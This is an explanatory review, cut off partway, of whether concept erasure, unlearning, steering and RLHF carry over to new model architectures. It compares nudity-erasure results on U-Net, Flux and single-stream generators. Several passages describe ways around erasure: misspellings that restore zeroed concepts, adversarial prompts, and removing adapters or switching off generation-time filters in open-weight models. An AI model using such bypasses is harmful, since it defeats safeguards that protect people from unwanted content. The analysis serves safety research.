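# Do AI safety techniques survive a change of model architecture?

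## Model architectures, safety techniques and what counts as survival

Researchers usually develop a safety technique on one kind of neural network, and developers often build the next generation of models differently. Several methods that stop an image generator from drawing a chosen subject, including ESD, UCE and MACE, edit the cross-attention layers, through which the text prompt influences the image. Z-Image, which Alibaba released in November 2025, has no such layers, and Jiang, Fan and colleagues (2026) had to rework the methods in *Z-Erase* to make them run on it without ruining its images.

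A network's architecture specifies which layers it has, how they connect and how information passes between them. Porting a technique means applying it to an architecture other than its original one, with whatever changes it needs to run. How well a technique ports depends partly on what is new in the architecture and partly on which component of the model the technique reads or changes. Most published tests cover three architecture changes, one in image generators and two in language models.

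### Image generators: from U-Net to single stream

A diffusion model makes a picture by starting from random noise and removing the noise in steps, guided by a prompt. Early versions of Stable Diffusion did this with a U-Net, a convolutional network that shrinks its representation of the image and then enlarges it again. The prompt enters through cross-attention. In attention, one position in a network computes weights over other positions and takes in a weighted mix of their contents. In cross-attention, the image features do this with an encoding of the text. They don't change the text encoding, which stays the same throughout. Jiang and colleagues point out that this separation of text from image features makes it easy to locate the parameters tied to a given concept.

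Stable Diffusion 3 (2024) replaced the U-Net with a transformer, a stack of identical blocks that process a sequence of tokens (here, word fragments and image patches). In its dual-stream design, MM-DiT, text and image tokens attend to each other jointly, but each kind has its own weights. The text representation now changes from layer to layer, as the image representation does. According to the survey *Generative Models* (2026), this design has nearly twice as many parameters per block as a single-stream design.

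A single-stream transformer drops the separate weights. Write $H_{img}$ and $H_{txt}$ for the image and text tokens inside a layer. To compute attention, a dual-stream block multiplies each by its own matrices, while a single-stream block uses one shared matrix for both:

$$Q_{img} = H_{img}W_Q, \qquad Q_{txt} = H_{txt}W_Q,$$

and likewise for the other two matrices that attention needs, $W_K$ and $W_V$. Anyone who edits $W_Q$ to change how the model handles a word also changes how it draws. Alibaba's own report, *Z-Image* (2025), gives efficiency as the reason for the choice: text and image interact at every layer, and six billion parameters suffice for a model that fits on consumer hardware.

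A generator labelled dual-stream can consist mostly of single-stream blocks. Flux, the standard example of a dual-stream generator, has 19 double-stream blocks followed by 38 single-stream ones, according to *MMDiff* (2026), so two thirds of its blocks share weights between text and image. LongCat-Image mixes the two kinds in the same proportion.

The field has also not settled on the newest design. Later releases have departed from the single stream, which Jiang and colleagues call the blueprint for the next generation of models. The *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (May 2026) describes a generator that keeps the MM-DiT backbone. *WeLM-Image* (November 2026) presents a model that again has two separate sets of parameters, now one for understanding and one for generation, joined by a common attention operation. A safety technique for image generators in 2026 therefore has to survive on several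 successor architectures at once.

### Language models: from dense to mixture-of-experts

Each block of a language model contains an attention layer and a feed-forward layer, and the feed-forward layers hold a large share of the parameters. In a dense model, every token uses all the feed-forward parameters. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model replaces the single feed-forward network with many smaller ones, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Raschka, a machine-learning writer, explains that this greatly increases the total number of parameters while each token still uses only a small part of them.

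The usual rule is top-$k$ routing. In the notation of Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *GRIP*, the router at layer $\ell$ is a matrix $\Theta_\ell$ with one row per expert. It turns the token's representation $x_\ell$ into a score for each expert, $s_\ell = \Theta_\ell x_\ell$. The set $\mathcal{S}_\ell$ contains the $k$ experts with the highest scores, and the layer's output is

$$y_\ell = \sum_{j \in \mathcal{S}_\ell} \frac{\exp(s_{\ell,j})}{\sum_{j' \in \mathcal{S}_\ell} \exp(s_{\ell,j'})}\, f_j(x_\ell),$$

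where $f_j(x_\ell)$ is the output of expert $j$. Suppose $k = 2$ and three experts score 2.0, 1.0 and 0.9. The first two supply the output, with weights of 0.73 and 0.27, and the third contributes nothing. Raise the third score to 1.1 and the second expert drops out altogether. A small change to the router can thus send a token through entirely different weights. When further training has this effect, the result is an expert selection shift, which has no counterpart in a dense model.

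Mixture-of-experts is now the usual design for large language models. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey from August, describes top-$k$ routing over many small experts as the mainstream approach. Raschka's *active parameter ratio* records that Amazon's Ergo, released on December 1, uses 55 billion of its 1.1 trillion parameters (5.0%) for each token; Meta's Muse Spark Open uses 5.1%. Image generators have been slower to adopt the design. Of the systems that *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) compared in April, Qwen-Image, Z-Image, Seedream and LongCat-Image were all dense. HunyuanImage 3.0, which activates eight of its 64 experts, was one of the exceptions.

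### Language models: from attention to recurrence

An attention layer compares each new token with all the earlier ones, so the computation grows with the square of the text's length. A recurrent model instead carries a fixed-size state from token to token, which must hold everything it retains of the earlier text. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024) describes the two best-known families, Mamba and RWKV. A Mamba layer moves information between positions with a convolution and a state-space model, a kind of running summary whose update rule depends on the input. RWKV alternates modules that mix information across time with modules that mix it across channels.

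One thing stays put. Transformers, Mamba and RWKV all have a residual stream, a running sum to which each layer adds its output:

$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + F_\ell(h_\ell).$$

$F_\ell$ may be attention or a recurrent layer, and a technique that works only on $h_\ell$ can ignore the difference, at least in principle.

Among current releases, hybrid models are more common than purely recurrent ones, which are rare. Raschka's *Attention Mechanism Distribution* counts designs across 138 model cards as of early December 2026. Linear-attention or similar recurrent layers appear alongside ordinary attention in 23 of them, and Mamba or related layers in another nine. Only one card, for xLSTM 7B, shows a model with no self-attention. The count is by card, not by model family. Raschka compiles the cards in *Inside the LLM Architecture Gallery* from published reports and configurations, so the count excludes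 closed models whose makers disclose no design.

Language models often combine the two changes. The model card for *Kimi K3*, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, lists 69 linear-attention layers and 24 full-attention layers, with 896 experts, 16 of them active for each token. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a much smaller model from October that combines Mamba layers, attention and 128 routed experts. Paulo and colleagues deliberately excluded hybrids from their tests because a model with attention blocks did not meet their definition of a recurrent network. Their results can therefore be applied to the hybrids in use today only by extrapolation.

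### Four safety techniques

Concept erasure changes an image or video generator so that it no longer produces a chosen subject, style or kind of content, such as nudity or a living artist's style. It modifies the parts of the model through which the prompt affects the output. In a U-Net, these are the cross-attention layers. ESD fine-tunes them, while UCE computes new values for the matrices that project the text. EraseAnything, a method for Flux, tunes the separate weights of the text branch.

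Unlearning does something similar with a language model's knowledge. It uses two sets of data: a forget set, whose influence it should remove, and a retain set, on which the model's behavior should stay the same. Ideally, the model ends up behaving as if its developers had trained it only on the retain set. Many methods train the model further, for instance to raise its error on the forget set while keeping it low on the retain set. Others push the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer) away from their usual values on harmful topics. The training can change any weights that aren't frozen, which in an MoE model may include the router.

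Steering leaves the weights alone. The researcher collects pairs of texts that do and do not show a behaviour $z$, and subtracts the model's average activations at some layer:

$$v_\ell = \mathbb{E}[h_\ell \mid z] - \mathbb{E}[h_\ell \mid \neg z].$$

While the model runs, the operator adds this steering vector to the residual stream, multiplied by a positive number to increase the behaviour or a negative number to reduce it. Paulo and colleagues, who used this version of the method, tried multipliers between about −3 and 3. In a recurrent model, the same subtraction also works on the state, so the operator can intervene there too.

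In RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare outputs, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The method needs outputs, scores and a way to adjust the weights, but no particular layer. The *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* describes an RLHF stage with reward models for aesthetics, agreement with the prompt, portrait quality, instruction following and visual consistency. None of these is a safety goal, though developers use the same method to train language models to refuse requests. Z-Image went through two rounds of RLHF, the first with DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse outputs without a separate reward model, and the second with GRPO, which scores each output against others for the same prompt.

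### Two scales of survival

The claim that a technique "still works" on a new model is ambiguous, partly because what carries over can be the artefact (the finished product), the procedure that makes it, or only the objective that the procedure optimises.

| Technique | Artefact | Procedure | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept erasure | Edited weights, or an adapter (a small set of added weights) | Change the layers that carry the prompt | Move predictions away from the concept, leave the rest |
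| Unlearning | Edited weights | Train further on the forget and retain sets | Lose the forget set, keep the retain set |
| Steering | A vector for one layer | Average activations, subtract, add the result while the model runs | Make a behaviour more or less likely |
| RLHF | Tuned weights and a reward model | Sample outputs, score them, update the weights | Raise the score |

Artefacts are the least portable because most are tied to the internals of a particular model. A steering vector has the same width as the model's residual stream, so it does not fit a model with a different width, and an edited cross-attention matrix cannot be used in a model without cross-attention. Even when the dimensions match, there is no reason to expect two separately trained models to use the same direction for the same concept. A reward model is a partial exception because it scores outputs without using the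 generator's layers.

The other scale is the outcome, which has four levels. A technique may work unchanged. It may work after re-implementation, when an engineer applies the same steps to layers with different names or shapes. It may need a new mechanism, a component that the original lacked and without which it fails. Or no working version may be known. Distinguishing re-implementation from a new mechanism takes judgement, but a fair test is whether a competent engineer could port the technique from the old paper and the new model's code without having to discover anything. The last outcome can change as research progresses. No working version of erasure was known for single-stream generators when Z-Image came out, but Jiang and colleagues later published a method that uses a new mechanism.

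ESD on Z-Image shows how the scales combine. ESD trains the edited model so that its prediction for a prompt with the unwanted concept $c$ matches a target that points away from that concept. In the form that Jiang and colleagues use, the target is

$$v_\theta(x_t, \varnothing, t) - \eta\,\big[v_\theta(x_t, c, t) - v_\theta(x_t, \varnothing, t)\big],$$

where $v_\theta$ is the original model's prediction for the noisy image $x_t$ at step $t$, $\varnothing$ is an empty prompt and $\eta$ sets how hard to push. This is the old objective with one substitution: the original predicted noise, and Z-Image predicts a velocity, the direction from noise towards an image. The old procedure, fine-tuning cross-attention, has nothing to act on. Jiang and colleagues added a gate that applies the weight changes to text tokens only and leaves the processing of image tokens frozen. On the first scale, then,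 the objective carried over. On the second, ESD needed a new mechanism.

### What else changes with the architecture

It is often wrong to put such failures down to architecture alone. Z-Image differs from the early Stable Diffusion models in its text encoder, its training data and the quantity it predicts, as well as in its layers. Jiang and colleagues ran their main tests on Z-Image Turbo, which had also gone through distillation, extra training that lets it finish a picture in about eight steps. *Visual Generation in the New Era* describes Z-Image as a test of whether separate text and image weights were ever necessary or only made up for weak encoders and loose data. But Z-Image's developers merged the text and image streams and used a stronger encoder and tighter data in the same model, so its success does not show how much each change contributed.

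The problem remains even when the architecture barely changes. Qwen-Image-2.0 has the same kind of backbone as its predecessor, but a new text encoder, image compressor, and data and training programme. If an erasure method worked on the older model and failed on this one, a different kind of backbone could not explain the failure.

A clean comparison would use two models that differ only in architecture, with the same size, training data, number of training tokens, objective, text encoder and later fine-tuning. Researchers would also have to put equal effort into tuning the safety technique for each model, since settings chosen on the old model favour it. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026), which studies overfitting and tests no safety technique, shows how the training could be matched. Its largest dense model and the MoE counterpart have the same depth and width, and each uses 998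 million parameters per token and trains on 20 billion tokens.

Even there, "equal size" depends on which parameters are counted, because the MoE model has 8.5 billion in total. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) suggests that neither the total nor the active count is the right one to match. Probes are small classifiers that read a property, in this case truth, from a model's activations. For Qwen3.5 35B-A3B, an MoE model with 35 billion parameters of which three billion are active, the probe's error was 0.044. The trend for dense models of the same family gives an error of 0.028 at 35 billion parameters and 0.089 at three billion. Matching on active parameters would therefore make the MoE model look easier to probe than its architecture warrants, and matching on total parameters would make it look harder.

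Among tests of actual safety techniques, Paulo and colleagues came closest to a clean comparison of architectures. They compared Mamba 2.8b with BTLM-3b, a transformer of similar size that was pretrained on the same dataset and fine-tuned on the same chat data. Their larger pair was less closely matched, because they fine-tuned the recurrent RWKV-v5 7b themselves but compared it with Llama-2-7b-chat, which Meta had tuned in its own way.

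Where no matched pair exists, an intervention on a single model can still isolate a cause. Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned Z-Image Turbo with and without their gate, and the pictures collapsed into noise only without it. Size, data and text encoder were identical in both runs, so the shared weights are the likely cause.

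## Tests of concept erasure on three designs of image generator

ESD, UCE and MACE were designed for the early Stable Diffusion models in 2023 and 2024. The methods compute their edits in different ways, but UCE, MACE and one of ESD's two versions rely on the same two properties of a U-Net. A few matrices process only the prompt, and they receive the same text encoding in every layer and at every denoising step.

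### How the U-Net methods work

In a cross-attention layer, a matrix $W_K$ turns the encoding of each word into a key, which determines how strongly each part of the image attends to that word. A second matrix, $W_V$, turns the encoding into a value, which is the information the image takes in from that word.

ESD adjusts weights by training. An image generator normally predicts the noise twice, with and without the prompt, and exaggerates the difference so that the picture follows the prompt more closely. ESD teaches the model to do the reverse for one concept. Training minimises the squared distance to the target described earlier for Z-Image, with noise predictions in place of velocities.

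Suppose the original model predicts 0.2 for one pixel without the prompt and 0.5 with it. With $\eta = 2$, the target is $0.2 - 2 \times 0.3 = -0.4$, so the prompt now pushes the picture away from the concept it names. ESD-x trains the cross-attention layers. ESD-u trains the other layers, and its developers intended it for concepts such as nudity, which a prompt can evoke without naming.

UCE needs no training. It takes the encodings $e_i$ of the words to erase, pairs each with the encoding $g_i$ of a harmless substitute, and adds a list of encodings $p_j$ that should keep their meaning. It then looks for a new matrix $W'$ that minimises

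$$\sum_i \| W' e_i - W g_i \|^2 + \lambda \sum_j \| W' p_j - W p_j \|^2 ,$$

which has an exact solution:

$$W' = \Big(\sum_i W g_i e_i^\top + \lambda \sum_j W p_j p_j^\top\Big)\Big(\sum_i e_i e_i^\top + \lambda \sum_j p_j p_j^\top\Big)^{-1} .$$

If there is one word of each kind and their encodings are perpendicular, the solution satisfies both $W'e = Wg$ and $W'p = Wp$ exactly. Real encodings overlap, so the solution is a compromise that gets worse as more words are erased. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *MACE* that UCE's ability to preserve other celebrities fell quickly once it had to erase more than ten.

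MACE combines both approaches. Lu and colleagues noticed that a text encoder spreads a word's meaning over its neighbours. When they replaced the encoding of "puppy" with that of the end-of-prompt marker, the model still drew a puppy. So to erase "airplane", MACE first applies the closed-form edit so that the other words in the prompt get the keys and values they would have had beside "sky". It then trains an adapter for each concept, a product of two thin matrices added to $W'$, for 50 steps on eight generated pictures. The training reduces the attention from the object's region of the picture to the word. A last closed-form step merges the adapters. After MACE had erased 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4 (SD v1.4), a face detector recognised them in 4.3% of the pictures meant to show them, down from 96.5%, and still recognised 100 other celebrities in 84.6% of theirs.

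### Why these methods lose their point of attachment

Flux, a dual-stream generator, joins the queries and keys of text and image before it computes attention:

$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{d}} \begin{bmatrix} Q_{img}K_{img}^\top & Q_{img}K_{txt}^\top \\ Q_{txt}K_{img}^\top & Q_{txt}K_{txt}^\top \end{bmatrix}\right).$$

The upper right block, in which image positions attend to words, now serves the function of cross-attention, but no layer is devoted to that function alone. Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *EraseAnything++*, give this as the main reason older methods do not transfer directly and why they leave "concept residue".

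How much this matters depends on the method. Methods that use gradient descent can still train the projection matrices that a dual-stream block has for the text alone. UCE is harder to adapt because its formula needs a fixed encoding $e_i$ for each word, and inside Flux a word's representation changes from layer to layer and depends on the partly generated image. In *GEM*, Grebe, Braun and colleagues (2026) therefore followed the UCE developers' suggestion and edited the layers that take in the text encodings before the first block. This was not possible on Stable Diffusion 3.5, which combines its text encodings before the projection, whereas Flux sends its two encodings to separate layers. They therefore left UCE out of their tests on Stable Diffusion 3.5.

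A single-stream model has no text-only matrices either, so any change to $W_Q$, $W_K$ or $W_V$ meant to suppress a word also alters the image tokens.

The text encoder changed along with the layers. SD v1.4 uses CLIP, which encodes a prompt as 77 × 768 numbers. Flux relies mainly on T5, which uses 256 × 4,096, about 18 times as many. Fan and colleagues argue that this makes some methods too computationally demanding, such as EAP, which searches for the prompts that an erasure is most likely to damage. They also found that T5 represents the meaning of single words poorly. Among the more than 30,000 entries in its vocabulary, those with encodings closest to that of "nude" were "lean", "deer" and "girl". A method that chooses related words by the distance between encodings will therefore choose badly on Flux. But a developer could also use T5 with a U-Net, so this obstacle doesn't depend on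 the layout of the attention layers.

### The same test on three models

Lu and colleagues tested nudity erasure on SD v1.4, Fan and colleagues on Flux.1 dev, and Jiang and colleagues on Z-Image Turbo, all in nearly the same way. They generated images from the 4,703 prompts of I2P, which tend to elicit inappropriate images, and counted exposed body parts with the detector NudeNet at a threshold of 0.6. The body parts counted include armpits and feet, so the totals overstate the amount of explicit content. Besides ESD, UCE and MACE, all three papers include Concept Ablation, which trains a model to treat the unwanted concept as a harmless substitute.

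| Method | SD v1.4 (U-Net) | Flux.1 dev (dual-stream) | Z-Image Turbo (single-stream) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 743 | 605 | 649 |
| ESD-u | 123 (17%) | 312 (52%) | 362 (56%) |
| ESD-x | 315 (42%) | 506 (84%) | 381 (59%) |
| UCE | 182 (24%) | 173 (29%) | 157 (24%) |
| MACE | 111 (15%) | 256 (42%) | 199 (31%) |
| Concept Ablation | 838 (113%) | 344 (57%) | 333 (51%) |

Each percentage is the share of the unedited model's detections that remained after editing. Jiang and colleagues could run the fine-tuning methods on Z-Image only with their gate.

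Taken at face value, the results show that the nudity left after erasure tripled for ESD-u and MACE and doubled for ESD-x between SD v1.4 and Flux. UCE appears almost unaffected, but it made Flux worse at drawing ordinary pictures, and a model that draws most things badly also draws fewer nudes. The CLIP score, which measures how well a picture matches its caption, fell only from 31.3 to 30.9 when UCE was applied to SD v1.4, but from 30.9 to 24.6 on Flux and from 31.5 to 21.7 on Z-Image. On Flux, FID, a measure of distance from real photographs, also rose from 21.3 to 30.7.

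Other rows fit the architectural explanation less well. ESD-x modifies cross-attention and ESD-u does not, yet ESD-u's remaining share grew by a larger factor. Concept Ablation did better on Flux than on SD v1.4, where it increased the number of detections. Once the gate lets the older methods run, their remaining share on the single-stream model is about the same as on Flux, or lower.

### Why the Flux figures carry little weight

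The middle column has a more serious problem. Fan and colleagues also report a test in which each method should erase the styles of 100 artists from Flux and preserve those of 100 others. For six older methods, the erasure and preservation scores match those that Lu and colleagues published for SD v1.4 to two decimal places. In both papers, ESD-x scores 20.89 for erasure and 21.21 for preservation, UCE scores 21.31 and 25.70, and MACE scores 22.59 and 28.58. Only the columns for general image quality differ. The scores for Forget-Me-Not, 29.63 and 28.90, are also the scores of unedited SD v1.4.

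Two different generators can't produce twelve matching values by coincidence. Whatever the reason, these scores don't show how the six methods perform on Flux. This also affects the paper's ranking, because the overall score is the difference between the two columns. EraseAnything++ comes first with 6.61, and MACE has the best score of any method from another group, 5.99. But MACE's score is for SD v1.4, so the ranking compares the new method on Flux with the old one on SD v1.4.

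The nudity counts show related patterns. All eight of ESD-u's counts on Flux equal its counts on SD v1.4 multiplied by 2.54 and rounded to whole numbers, so 32 becomes 81, 30 becomes 76, and 19 becomes 48. Yet the unedited models differ a good deal in what they draw, with 266 detections of female breasts on SD v1.4 and 152 on Flux. UCE's counts on the two models differ by no more than three in any class. The unedited models' counts are within two of each other in four of the eight classes.

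These rows are too similar to treat as independent measurements of two generators, so the rise from 17% to 52% for ESD-u is not usable evidence that the change of architecture weakened the method. MACE's counts show no such pattern, but they come from the same table and need to be replicated before anyone relies on them.

Even accurate figures would not show whether architecture was the cause. Flux has 12 billion parameters, many more than SD v1.4, and it also differs in training data, text encoder and training objective. In both papers, the people who ran the older methods were also proposing a competing one.

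### Independent measurements on Flux

Grebe and colleagues, a different group, re-implemented ESD and Concept Ablation for Flux and ran UCE from its public code. They also tested the nudity-erasure checkpoint released by EraseAnything's developers, and EraseFlow, a 2025 method that trains on whole denoising trajectories. For nudity, they measured the share of pictures in which NudeNet detected anything, using 931 nudity prompts from I2P and 100 pictures generated from plain requests such as "a photo of a naked person". For celebrities, they asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether it recognised the person.

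| Method on Flux | Unsafe, I2P prompts | Unsafe, plain requests | Einstein recognised after erasure | Three other celebrities recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 77% | 100% | 100% |
| ESD | 17.6% | 56% | 1% | 55% |
| UCE | 18.7% | 73% | 0% | 77% |
| Concept Ablation | 12.4% | 53% | not tested | not tested |
| EraseAnything | 17.7% | 42% | not tested | not tested |
| EraseFlow | 9.8% | 42% | 2% | 58% |
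| GEM | 6.8% | 10% | 1% | 83% |

On nudity, the older methods are indeed weak on Flux. On the I2P prompts, ESD leaves 87% of the unsafe pictures and UCE leaves 93%. But EraseAnything, a method designed for Flux, leaves 88%, whereas Fan and colleagues report that it leaves 33% of detected body parts. Counting body parts instead of pictures may explain some of that gap, but probably not all of it.

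The two teams' results differ even more for UCE. In Fan and colleagues' test, UCE removes most nudity but ruins the pictures, while in Grebe and colleagues' test it removes almost none and leaves the CLIP score unchanged. Because two ports of UCE to the same model gave such different results, a claim that it does or doesn't work on Flux means little unless it states the layers and settings used.

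The old methods did carry over to Flux for named people and characters. ESD and UCE almost completely erase Albert Einstein, Angela Merkel and the cartoon characters Stitch and Son Goku. For the characters, UCE gives the best result of any method in the comparison. The erased character is recognisable in at most one picture in 100, and other characters stay intact in 95%. A name is a narrow target that the prompt has to mention, whereas many prompts lead to nudity without using the word.

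ESD also ran on Stable Diffusion 3.5 after re-implementation. It reduced the number of recognisable pictures of Stitch from 100 to 6, while three other characters remained recognisable in 83% of their pictures. On Flux, Grebe and colleagues had to cut ESD's learning rate to a tenth. EraseFlow needed even more careful tuning. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, Stitch was recognisable in around 77% of pictures after 14 rounds of training and in none after 15. Settings chosen for one architecture are therefore unreliable on another, even when the code runs without trouble.

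Because Grebe and colleagues trained the same parameters with ESD and with their own method, their results also help to separate the point of attachment from the objective. Both methods put small adapters on the query and key matrices of Flux's dual-stream blocks, about 7.5 million trainable parameters in all. GEM trains the edited model $v_\theta$ against a frozen copy $v_{\theta^*}$, using a safe prompt $\hat{c}$ alongside the unwanted one:

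$$L = \max\big(0,\; \|v_\theta(x_t, c) - v_{\theta^*}(x_t, \hat{c})\| - \eta\, \|v_\theta(x_t, c) - v_{\theta^*}(x_t, c)\| \big).$$

The first term pulls the prediction towards the safe prompt and the second pushes it away from the unsafe one. GEM also trains on several consecutive early steps of a trajectory at once. It leaves 34% of the unsafe pictures, while ESD leaves 87%. The loss of cross-attention cannot explain that difference, since neither method had cross-attention to work with.

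Some of ESD's weakness here may come from its settings. Grebe and colleagues ran it with a negative guidance of 1.0. Fan and colleagues, who use a similar loss in EraseAnything++, found 231 detections at that strength and 182 at 2.0. The choice of target words also matters. Lu and colleagues erased "nudity", "naked", "erotic" and "sexual" from SD v1.4, while Grebe and colleagues erased only "nudity" in their main test. When Grebe and colleagues erased all four words, UCE's unsafe rate on I2P fell from 18.7% to 14.7%, but ESD's rose to 19.7%.

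Grebe and colleagues do not provide the same test on a U-Net. *Erased but not forgotten* (Braun, Grebe and colleagues, 2026) comes closer with control runs that involve no attack. In these runs, ESD left 275 detections on Flux and 197 on SD v1.4, while UCE left 245 on Flux and 83 on SD v1.4. *Differential Vector Erasure* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) also compares many of the older methods on Flux, but Zhang, Zhong and colleagues ported some of them with code from the EraseAnything repository, so their comparison is not a fully independent check.

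### What the redesigns changed

The simplest part of the move to Flux is the loss, where EraseAnything replaces noise with velocity, as the port of ESD to Z-Image does. In the dual-stream blocks, it trains adapters on the text's query and key matrices, the nearest equivalent of the old cross-attention matrices. An engineer could have made both changes from the ESD paper and the Flux code.

Fan and colleagues found that this was not enough and added a penalty on attention. The link between word and picture now lies in the joint attention matrix, so they train the model to shrink the columns that belong to the unwanted word. Setting those columns to zero also removes the concept, without training, but a misspelling such as "Nikke" for "Nike" restores it. When Jiang and colleagues tested zeroed columns on Z-Image, ordinary prompts for nudity succeeded 22% of the time, and prompts from the adversarial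 set Ring-A-Bell succeeded 83% of the time. With Z-Erase, the rates were 11% and 25%.

Because T5, the new text encoder, measures word similarity poorly, EraseAnything++ uses a language model to suggest unrelated concepts that the edited generator should still draw correctly. When Fan and colleagues replaced these suggestions with random nouns, detections hardly changed (186 against 182), but FID rose from 21.7 to 22.7. The language model's suggestions therefore help preserve other content but do little for the erasure itself.

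The gate that Jiang and colleagues added for single-stream models has no equivalent in the older methods. It changes each projection from $H' = HW$ to

$$H' = HW + S_T H\, \Delta W ,$$

where $S_T$ is a diagonal matrix with a 0 for every image token and a 1 for every text token. Written out for the two kinds of token, this gives

$$H'_{img} = H_{img} W, \qquad H'_{txt} = H_{txt}(W + \Delta W).$$

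The model now has one matrix for images and another for text, as a dual-stream block does. The gate in effect restores the separation that Z-Image's designers removed, but only for the edit. The edit still affects the picture because image tokens attend to text tokens whose keys and values have changed. Edits to cross-attention in a U-Net work the same way.

MACE's final output is an ordinary set of weights, but a gated edit cannot be merged into the shared matrix because image tokens must still use the original. Anyone who releases the edited model must therefore supply either modified code or two copies of each matrix. If the model is open, users can restore the original by removing the adapter.

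The evidence that the gate is necessary consists of pictures. When Jiang and colleagues trained different combinations of the query, key and value matrices, in all layers, a few layers or a single one, the output always turned to noise or heavy artefacts. Training the feed-forward layers left the pictures intact but did almost nothing to erase the concept. The damage from training the matrices looks too large to doubt, but its size is unknown because the paper gives no detection count or quality score for the collapsed models. The pictures compare choices of matrix and layer, so they don't show whether a much smaller learning rate would have helped.

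Z-Erase adds an automatic balance between erasing and preserving. With the gate in place, it reduces nudity detections on Z-Image Turbo from 649 to 161, about 25% of the original count, while FID barely changes (26.3 to 26.5). Pictures that a classifier flags as violent fall from 1,086 to 324. On HunyuanImage 3.0, the other open single-stream model at the time, nudity detections fall from 628 to 145, compared with 231 for EraseAnything.

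The results of these experiments again depend heavily on the set-up. ESD-u and ESD-x leave 362 and 381 detections on Z-Image, but 206 remained when Jiang and colleagues trained with only their own version of ESD's loss, behind the same gate. Z-Erase and EraseAnything++ also share several authors, so the single-stream results need independent replication as much as the Flux results do.

### Methods that avoid the changed layers

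Some methods carry over more easily because they act on a component that the new architecture kept. HiRM edits only the CLIP text encoder. Flux still uses that encoder from the Stable Diffusion line, alongside T5, so HiRM carries over even though every layer after the encoder is different. However, Diff-Q also works on the text encoder and transfers poorly.

Differential Vector Erasure acts at the other end, on the model's output. At each step it computes the velocity for the unwanted concept and for a harmless one, and takes the difference $\Delta v = v_{anc} - v_{era}$, which points from the unwanted concept to the harmless one. It then measures how far the velocity for the user's prompt lies along that direction:

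$$s = \frac{v_{user} \cdot \Delta v}{\|\Delta v\|} .$$

If $s$ is below a threshold $\tau$, the method adds a correction of length $\gamma(\tau - s)$ in the direction of $\Delta v$. Zhang and colleagues use $\tau = -15$ and $\gamma = 3$. A prompt with $s = -20$ therefore gets a correction of 15 and ends at −5, while one with $s = -10$ doesn't change. The threshold is meant to protect unrelated prompts, whose scores fluctuate around zero.

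None of these steps refers to a layer or a weight matrix, so the method should run on any generator that predicts a velocity from a prompt, including a single-stream one, although Zhang and colleagues' main experiments use Flux. The basic version evaluates the model two extra times per sampling step for each concept. Computing average differences in advance avoids these extra evaluations.

This approach is the easiest to port because it is independent of the weights, but that independence also makes it a weaker safeguard. Lu and colleagues object that anyone with the source code can switch off any method that acts during generation. This hardly matters for a company that serves a model through its own interface, but for a model with public weights, the approach gives the least protection.

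### Erasure in video

In a video generator, a concept that is absent from the opening frames can return later, as information passes between frames. Open-Sora 2, an open model, resembles Flux in its attention layers, T5 encoder and velocity objective, but its attention also runs across frames.

To measure how often this happens, Fan and colleagues generated clips of 129 frames, kept those in which NudeNet found nothing in the first tenth, and counted how many showed nudity afterwards. When they applied the erasure training only to the first frame, the concept returned in 23.57% of these clips. When they extended the loss and the attention penalty to the whole clip, it returned in 7.18%. The two versions produced similar shares of clips that began clean (88% and 91%, averaged across their four tests), so the difference arises later in the clip. For ordinary objects, such as an ImageNet class,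 the rate fell from 24.4% to 6.7%.

Part of the effect may arise simply because an imperfect erasure has more than a hundred additional frames in which to fail. Those failures would still count against a method tested only on single images.

A video method can also lower the count of frames with nudity by making videos that are nearly still. On one set of prompts, VideoEraser, an earlier method, reduced the share of frames with nudity from 58.6% to 21.5%, but the share of clips with real movement fell from 57.6% to 19.4%. On the same prompts, EraseAnything++ reduced the share of frames with nudity to 17.3% and kept movement in 55.8% of clips.

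## Tests of unlearning on dense and mixture-of-experts language models

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model predicts the next token from text just as a dense model does, so the usual unlearning methods run on it without modification. Unlike the older erasure methods, which depend on cross-attention, these methods don't depend on one kind of layer. They lower the model's score on the forget set, but on several MoE models they also destroy most of the model's general ability.

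### The objective and the four methods

Most unlearning methods look for weights $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_\theta \; \ell_f(\theta; D_f) + \lambda\, \ell_r(\theta; D_r),$$

where $D_f$ is the forget set, $D_r$ is the retain set and $\lambda$ sets how much the retain set counts. The methods differ mainly in the two losses.

Gradient ascent uses only the first term, for which it takes the ordinary training loss on the forget set and reverses its sign. The ordinary loss is high when the model gives the correct next token a low probability, so training with the sign reversed makes the forget text less likely, without limit. Gradient difference adds the ordinary training loss on the retain set.

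NPO, negative preference optimisation, puts a floor under the first term. It compares the model's probability for a forget text, $\pi_\theta$, with the original model's, $\pi_{ref}$:

$$\ell_f = -\frac{2}{\beta} \log \sigma\!\left(-\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{ref}}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. With $\beta = 1$ this equals $2\log(1 + \pi_\theta/\pi_{ref})$. The loss starts at 1.39 and is down to 0.19 once the text is a tenth as likely as before, so further training has little left to gain.

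RMU, representation misdirection for unlearning, works on the activations $h$ at one layer:

$$\| h(x_f) - c\,v \|^2 + \alpha\, \| h(x_r) - h_{ref}(x_r) \|^2 .$$

Here $v$ is a random direction and $c$ is a large number. Training changes the activations on forget texts $x_f$ so that the later layers can't use them, and keeps the activations on retain texts $x_r$ as they were in the original model.

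*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced both RMU and the standard test for it, WMDP. The test has 3,668 multiple-choice questions that serve as a proxy for hazardous knowledge of biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Each question has four options, so a model that has forgotten everything scores about 0.25 by guessing. The usual check on what the model retains is MMLU, a broad four-option test of academic knowledge.

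### The pilot study

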